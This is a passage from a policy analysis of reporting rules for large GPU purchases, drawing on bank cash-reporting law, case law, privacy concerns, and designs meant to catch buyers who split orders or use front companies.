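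The number of reports depends on the reporting threshold. At an assumed price of $50,000 per GPU, NVIDIA's data-center revenue of $89.0 billion in one quarter would correspond to about 7.1 million GPUs a year. With a threshold of 1,000 GPUs, NVIDIA's own sales could produce at most about 7,100 reports a year, though resales would add to the total. At half an hour each, two people could read all 7,100 in a year without a screening program. A total of 100,000 reports is more plausible with a threshold of around ten GPUs. The higher threshold would leave far fewer reports to read, but a hidden buyer could stay below it by using only a few front companies.

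### Who would do the reading

No US agency now has the job of watching domestic GPU purchases. BIS would be a natural choice because it already measures chips by TPP and knows how smugglers have disguised their orders. FinCEN knows much less about chips, but it has decades of experience collecting reports from thousands of businesses and letting other agencies search them. The FBI would probably use the data, whichever agency kept it.

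Several parts of the government already share responsibility for chip policy. BIS released the November export rule, but Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A reporting law would have to name one agency to follow up on the reports, or each might assume another was doing it.

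BIS would have trouble taking on the work with its current staff. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in July that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 of them abroad. He asked for 669 positions, including 65 abroad, and for the unit's budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler had a reason to stress his staff's workload because he was asking for money, but the smuggling cases make his account believable.

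BIS's full request for fiscal year 2027 was $450 million and 1,077 positions across the agency, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The request included 290 more enforcement agents and 57 more positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases.

Adding positions doesn't immediately add staff. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that about 9% of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and that the agency had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Miller & Chevalier describe significant staff turnover and slower licence decisions since then. A shortage of staff may not have been the only problem. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports allegations by some former Commerce Department officials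 that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

If an investigator spent 20 hours on each of the 2,018 flagged reports in the screening example, calling the seller and checking the buyer and the site, the work would take about 40,000 hours a year. That is full-time work for 22 people, or about 7% of the enforcement unit's 299 positions. Unless Congress paid for more staff, the unit would have to neglect other cases to do it. Investigators would have good reason to put the smuggling cases first, because domestic buyers generally break no export rule.

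According to IRS Criminal Investigation, the IRS leads or takes part in teams in all 94 federal judicial districts that meet regularly to review bank reports and assign leads to the right agency. A GPU regulator might need only one such team, since a few companies make most large sales, but the team would need members who could tell a normal server order from a strange one.

### Privacy and the Supreme Court

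Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s give the government broad power to collect and use bank records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks, customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. The Court held, six to three, that requiring banks to report large cash transactions did not violate the banks' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. It did not decide whether the reports violated the customers' rights, because none of the customers had shown that they made transactions large enough to report.

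The second case, *United States v. Miller* (1976), concerned a Georgia man suspected of running an untaxed whiskey distillery. Investigators had subpoenaed his checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Court ruled 7–2 that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had chosen to give the banks the information. Congress responded in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which gives bank customers some protection when federal agencies ask for their records but still lets banks file the reports that other laws require.

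By the same reasoning, a law requiring sellers to report large GPU orders would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. A buyer gives the seller a name and delivery address, just as a depositor gives information to a bank. But two justices in the *Shultz* majority warned that much more extensive reporting could raise difficult constitutional questions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court also refused to apply *Miller* to detailed records of where a person's phone had been. A report on one purchase reveals much less than those records, but a rule requiring constant reports on how buyers used their GPUs might be harder to defend.

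Privacy groups object to CTRs even if they are constitutional. Two representatives told GAO that a CTR is not a sign of suspicious behaviour, and that collecting information on lawful transactions could lead to a vast surveillance database. Two said that some people may avoid banks to protect their privacy. One of them added that the reports disadvantage people who rely on cash, including those with low incomes or no legal immigration status. In a 2021 federal survey, privacy was the third most common reason people without a bank account gave for not having one.

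The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that institutions filed more than 28.7 million Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025, most of them triggered by large amounts of cash rather than suspicion of a crime. It also argues that the reports start few IRS investigations, but says 9.2% of investigations began with a CTR. That figure covers only investigations that began with a Bank Secrecy Act report. About 1.1% of all investigations began with a CTR, which makes Cato's argument stronger.

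Investigators reply that starting a case is only one use of a CTR. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, calls the reports "essential puzzle pieces" and says they often serve as evidence that a crime took place. Many officials also told GAO that CTRs were more likely than other sources to be accurate, or contained information they couldn't get elsewhere. These are good reasons to keep some CTRs, but they don't show that investigators need all 21.5 million a year.

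A database is also a risk if the agency that keeps it loses control of the contents. FedScoop reported that Treasury's inspector general found problems with how FinCEN handled its agreements to share Bank Secrecy Act data with other agencies. A list of GPU sales could be especially tempting to thieves, because it would show where to find millions of dollars' worth of hardware that is easy to resell. An AI company's competitors could also use it to work out how large a model the company was planning to train.

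How much privacy individuals lose would depend mostly on the size of purchase that triggers a report. If the threshold were 1,000 GPUs, nearly all the buyers named in the database would be companies and universities, but a threshold of ten gaming cards would also bring in the names and home addresses of people who run small animation studios or build computers for friends.

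## Changes to the design that make splitting harder

A buyer can try to avoid a report by splitting a large GPU order among many sellers, dates or straw buyers, or by letting other people buy the cards and acquiring them by resale. A GPU rule copied from the CTR, with each seller adding up a day's orders, would do little about any of this. Other reporting systems count differently, and the woman who owns Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood is a useful test of them. She bought 1,700 H100s from three sellers in about 16 months, with no order above 450.

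### Totals over a month instead of a day

Since April 2019, Italy has required banks, payment companies and the post office to tell its financial intelligence unit, the UIF, about anyone who moves at least €10,000 in cash in a calendar month. Institutions count every cash transaction of €1,000 or more and add deposits and withdrawals together (UIF, 2019). If a man deposits €4,000 on the 3rd, withdraws €3,000 on the 12th and deposits €3,500 on the 25th, his total is €10,500, so his bank reports all three transactions. A US bank would not file a CTR for the same pattern in dollars.

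The institution matches transactions by the tax codes of both its customers and the people who carry out the transactions, and it names any beneficial owner. If it has nothing to report that month, it has to say so. A similar rule for GPU sellers would help a regulator notice a seller that had stopped reporting altogether, but not one that left out some of its sales.

The monthly total captures a lot of money that a single-transaction rule would miss. UIF's *Le comunicazioni oggettive* (2020) gives results for the first eight months, when institutions reported 33.5 million transactions worth almost €178 billion. Nearly 90% of the transactions were below €10,000, and these made up about 57% of the value. Most of these smaller transactions were probably innocent, since the median deposit was €3,180, which could easily be a few days' takings at a shop.

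The drawback is a much larger database. Italy's UIF estimated that it would receive about 50 million transactions a year, close to the number in France, which uses similar criteria. US institutions file about 21 million CTRs a year for a population more than five times Italy's, although one CTR can cover several transactions.

There is less evidence on whether the Italian reports expose people who split their cash transactions. About 27,000 of the accounts in these reports had also appeared in suspicion reports over the previous three years. The UIF can therefore add detail to suspicions it already has, but this overlap is not evidence that the monthly reports led it to anyone new. There appears to be no published estimate of how much splitting the rule has prevented or revealed.

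Splitting deposits among banks still works in Italy, because each institution adds up only its own transactions. Someone who deposits €9,000 a month at each of five banks never appears in the database. Customers can also avoid being reported by keeping each deposit below €1,000, because smaller deposits don't count toward the monthly total. A GPU rule that covered only eight-GPU servers could safely ignore orders of fewer than eight GPUs, but if the rule also covered gaming cards, a buyer could avoid it indefinitely by ordering seven at a time.

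A yearly total at each seller would stop a buyer from avoiding a report by waiting for the next month. In the earlier example with 20 separate sellers, it raised the number of names needed for 10,000 cards from five to 56. But it would not catch the owner of the four companies, because no company bought 1,000 GPUs from one seller in a year.

### Every sale in one ledger

A regulator could instead drop the reporting threshold and collect a record of every sale. GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to the CTR would reduce their burden most. Six preferred to send FinCEN all their cash transactions without writing a report, and seven preferred to file only SARs. The answers suggest that some businesses find it easier to send everything than to work out what to report. They don't show that FinCEN would find more criminals this way, because the question was about paperwork.

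The main advantage for GPUs is that the regulator could use record linkage to add up a buyer's orders from every seller. It would still need a threshold for investigating a buyer, but it could keep that threshold secret, as banks do with the settings of their monitoring software, so that buyers wouldn't know what total to stay below. It could also lower the threshold as training methods improved.

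The ledger need not be enormous. At eight GPUs per server, the earlier estimate of 7.1 million NVIDIA data-center GPUs a year comes to about 890,000 servers. One record per server would be less than 2% of the number of cash transactions Italy expected to collect. Including gaming cards and resales would add many more records and bring in far more small sellers.

Many US states use a shared electronic ledger to enforce federal limits on how much pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine, a person can buy in a day and in 30 days. Pharmacies enter each sale, and the system blocks a purchase that would put the buyer over the limit, even if the earlier purchases were at other pharmacies. Illegal drug makers responded by recruiting more people to buy within the limit. Police call these recruits smurfs, the same nickname investigators gave to cash couriers. A ledger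 makes it much harder for one person to exceed the limit by using many sellers, but it doesn't show who sent the buyer.

The same would be true of the four companies, since the program described earlier would still miss Dogwood.

Resale is another weakness. States can track used cars partly because a buyer needs the registration to drive legally. A used GPU works without registration, so a private buyer would have little reason to record the sale unless someone was likely to inspect the card later.

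In November 2026, the US regulators FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules* (2025), which also lists later rules.

### Lower lines in chosen places

Investigators who want more small transactions in the database can also ask for an order that lowers the reporting threshold in one area for a limited time. Congress gave the Treasury the power to issue these orders in 1988, because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on one of these orders, explains how they were meant to work. An order lasts up to 180 days unless the Treasury renews it, and the businesses that receive it normally have to keep it secret. The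 Treasury explained the secrecy in 1989 by saying that criminals who knew where the lower threshold applied would "move on to another non-targeted branch".

In March 2025 FinCEN issued a public order requiring money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to file a CTR for any cash transaction above $200, starting on April 14. FinCEN wanted to find drug cartels that were sending money to Mexico in small amounts. Some of the ZIP codes were surrounded by others where the usual $10,000 threshold still applied.

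Esperanza Gomez Escobar owns Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego business that cashes checks and sends money. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. She estimated that the order covered at least 99% of the business's transactions. She said that in the week the order applied, she lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to. A similar business outside the area was a five-minute drive away, and one customer told her that a competitor in an unaffected ZIP code had called to invite him there.

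This is good evidence that customers will move to avoid a report, but it does not show that they were criminals. Many feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. The figures also come from a business that was suing to stop the order, although other businesses in San Diego and Texas reported similar losses.

Ten Texas businesses won a separate injunction in May 2025 in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. One estimated that its monthly reports would rise from 10 to 3,288, and another expected an increase from 31 to 7,276. The government conceded that it had no real information on whether FinCEN could act on the new reports or whether they had revealed anything useful about cartels, though the order had been in effect for only four weeks. The judge also found that the order probably violated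 the Fourth Amendment, and declined to extend the Supreme Court's approval of reports on large cash transactions to everyday ones of $200. The same objection could apply more readily to a ledger of every gaming card sold than to a report on a purchase of 1,000 GPUs.

FinCEN raised the reporting threshold to $1,000 in September 2025 and added parts of Arizona. In March 2026 it extended the order to New Mexico (*Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit then upheld Gomez Escobar's injunction in July. The court decided that the original order was probably in effect a general rule, that FinCEN should have asked for public comment first, and that it had failed to consider the cost to businesses.

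The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), keeps the $1,000 threshold and runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico. The Institute for Justice, which represents Gomez Escobar, points out in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) that the order no longer includes California or Arizona, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings are binding.

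The government has since lost in Texas as well. At a Fifth Circuit hearing in November 2025, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod said that FinCEN had left out ZIP codes five minutes from those it chose (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025)). On December 7, 2026, the court upheld a block on the order and criticized the dollar figure most harshly, according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026).

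Axios' *Treasury uses new tech targeting money lenders along Mexican border* (2025) describes the FinCEN operation that comes closest to a measured result. FinCEN reviewed more than a million cash transactions and 87,000 SARs, then issued six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the IRS and more than 50 compliance letters. These targeted money services businesses that might have broken the rules, not their customers. The same businesses also file ordinary CTRs, so it is unclear how many of the transactions were reported under the border order. The operation therefore can't show whether the lower reporting threshold exposed people who had been splitting their cash.

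GPU buyers could avoid a public local reporting threshold even more easily, because they can order from another state without leaving home. A secret threshold might work better. Suppose a buyer splits an order among five of 20 sellers, and the regulator has secretly given two of the 20 a much lower threshold. The chance that the buyer uses at least one of those two is about 45%, and it rises to 76% if the buyer uses ten sellers. Splitting the order more widely would therefore increase the risk of a report, as long as no seller warned the buyer.

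FinCEN can already direct geographic targeting orders at nonfinancial businesses, but the orders have to serve the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, and buying many GPUs is not in itself a financial crime. *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, suggests that the court's reasoning may extend to orders on nonfinancial businesses. An order to two named sellers, based on evidence about each, would be much closer to what the court described as lawful than one covering every computer shop in a county.

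### Reports on particular goods

The EU will track sales of a few expensive goods however the buyer pays. Under its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, dealers will have to report sales of cars for at least €250,000, and of boats and aircraft for at least €7.5 million, when the buyer wants them for non-commercial use. Banks that help with these purchases will have to report them too. The regulation does not apply until July 2027, so there are no results yet.

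If both the buyer and the seller had to report each GPU sale, a regulator could notice when the seller's report was missing. AUSTRAC found Commonwealth Bank's missing reports in a similar way. The rule would have to cover commercial buyers, though, since they are the most likely to need thousands of GPUs.

The EU's list avoids the problem of splitting because a buyer can't divide the purchase of a yacht into smaller ones. GPUs, like guns, can be bought a few at a time. US gun dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns from them within five business days, whatever the method of payment, but a buyer can avoid this report by using a second dealer or waiting a week. A report on GPU sales would need some other way to add up purchases.

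### Declaring what a person holds

All these systems rely on sellers or banks to report individual transactions. A government could instead require owners to declare how much computing power they have. The US already requires a similar declaration for foreign bank accounts. A US person whose foreign accounts are worth more than $10,000 in total at any time in the year must file an annual report with FinCEN. The total includes accounts that an agent holds on the person's behalf, and accounts held by a company if the person owns more than half of it.

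A GPU version might require an annual declaration from anyone who controlled more than 1,000 H100-equivalents at any time in the year. The owner of the four companies would have to declare all 1,700 of her H100s, regardless of how many sellers she had used or how long she had taken. That would include the 200 from February 2025, which had dropped out of the ledger's yearly total. If she sold 800 to another company, that company would have to include them in its own holdings.

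The obvious weakness of relying on buyers to report is that they could simply not file. Since 2010, federal law has put pressure on foreign banks to identify their American customers, so the IRS can compare the banks' information with the customers' own reports of their foreign accounts. A ledger of sales could provide the same check for GPUs. Electricity use might also help, though a large power bill does not show what kind of chips a building contains.

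Even if a buyer ignored a requirement to declare her GPUs, that violation could be easier to prove than structuring. An inspector who found 1,700 GPUs and no declaration would not have to show why the buyer had ordered them in five batches. The buyer could still claim that the GPUs belonged to four independent companies, so investigators would have to show that she controlled all four.

The IRS fined a woman $1 million for not reporting foreign accounts, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Orders New Look At IRS' Loss On FBAR Jury Rights*. A Texas court ruled in 2025 that the IRS had violated her right to a jury trial, but the Fifth Circuit has told the Texas court to reconsider. A GPU regulator that imposed fines this large itself could face the same dispute.

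### A ban on splitting and on hidden buyers

Congress could make it a crime to split GPU orders to avoid a report, as it did with cash transactions. It could also require buyers to say whether they are buying for someone else, and punish those who lie. Companies could still use purchasing agents, as long as the agents name the companies they are buying for.

Gun law offers a precedent by requiring anyone who buys a gun from a dealer to state on a federal form that they are the actual buyer. Bruce Abramski stated that he was buying a pistol for himself when he was buying it for his uncle. His uncle could legally own it, but in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld Abramski's conviction 5–4 because the false answer was itself a crime. A similar rule would suit GPUs, since a hidden buyer is usually allowed to own them too.

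A ban can make people less willing to help a buyer split orders or hide behind someone else, or more willing to talk when investigators find them, but it doesn't reveal who is doing it. If a ban raised each helper's chance of exposing the scheme from 0.5% to 1%, the chance that a scheme with 56 helpers would be exposed would rise from 24.5% to 43%. With only five helpers, it would still be about 5%. The threat of prison also gives people a reason to keep quiet once they have helped, so the law might need to offer leniency to those who come forward early.

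### The six changes compared

The table assumes that the regulator adopts each change on its own.

| Change | Many sellers | Many dates | Straw buyers | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer total at each seller | No | Yes, within the period | No | No |
| Central ledger of every sale | Yes | Yes, if it keeps old sales | Only if records share a detail | Only if every resale is recorded |
| Temporary lower line | Partly, if secret | Partly, while it lasts | No | No |
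| Report on particular goods | No | No | No | Only dealers' sales |
| Declaration of holdings | Yes, if honest | Yes, if honest | Only if the real owner declares | Yes, if honest |
| Ban on splitting and hidden buyers | Punishes it if found | Punishes it if found | Punishes it if found | No |

A ledger and a declaration would work better together, because the regulator could compare what people bought with what they said they had. But the owner of the four companies could declare Alder, Birch and Cedar's 1,250 GPUs and leave out Dogwood's 450. The totals would match the ledger, and Dogwood would be too small to need a declaration of its own.

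### What purchase reports leave out

Sellers can't report sales made before the rule began. If the number of GPUs ever sold doubled every year, those sold before the rule would still make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three, ignoring any that wore out. They would also be slower than new ones, so their share of computing power would probably be smaller. But a buyer who expected the rule could stock up before it started. A declaration of holdings would cover these GPUs, although the regulator would have no sale records to check it against.

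Purchases abroad are another gap. A US rule could require importers to report GPUs, much as travellers must report carrying more than $10,000 in cash across the border. FinCEN (2025) received 152,100 of those border reports in fiscal 2024. But a US company could buy GPUs through a foreign subsidiary, use them in another country, and combine them with machines at home through low-communication training. US regulators would need the other country's help to find out about the sale. Chip location checks would estimate where a chip is instead of recording who bought it. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, proposed requiring these checks for exported chips.

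A developer may also not need to buy GPUs. In the earlier calculation, 1,700 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 days. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that run would cost about $2.1 million, compared with $51 million to buy the GPUs at $30,000 each. Even a developer who wasn't trying to avoid reporting would naturally rent for a short project, and no purchase report would name that developer.
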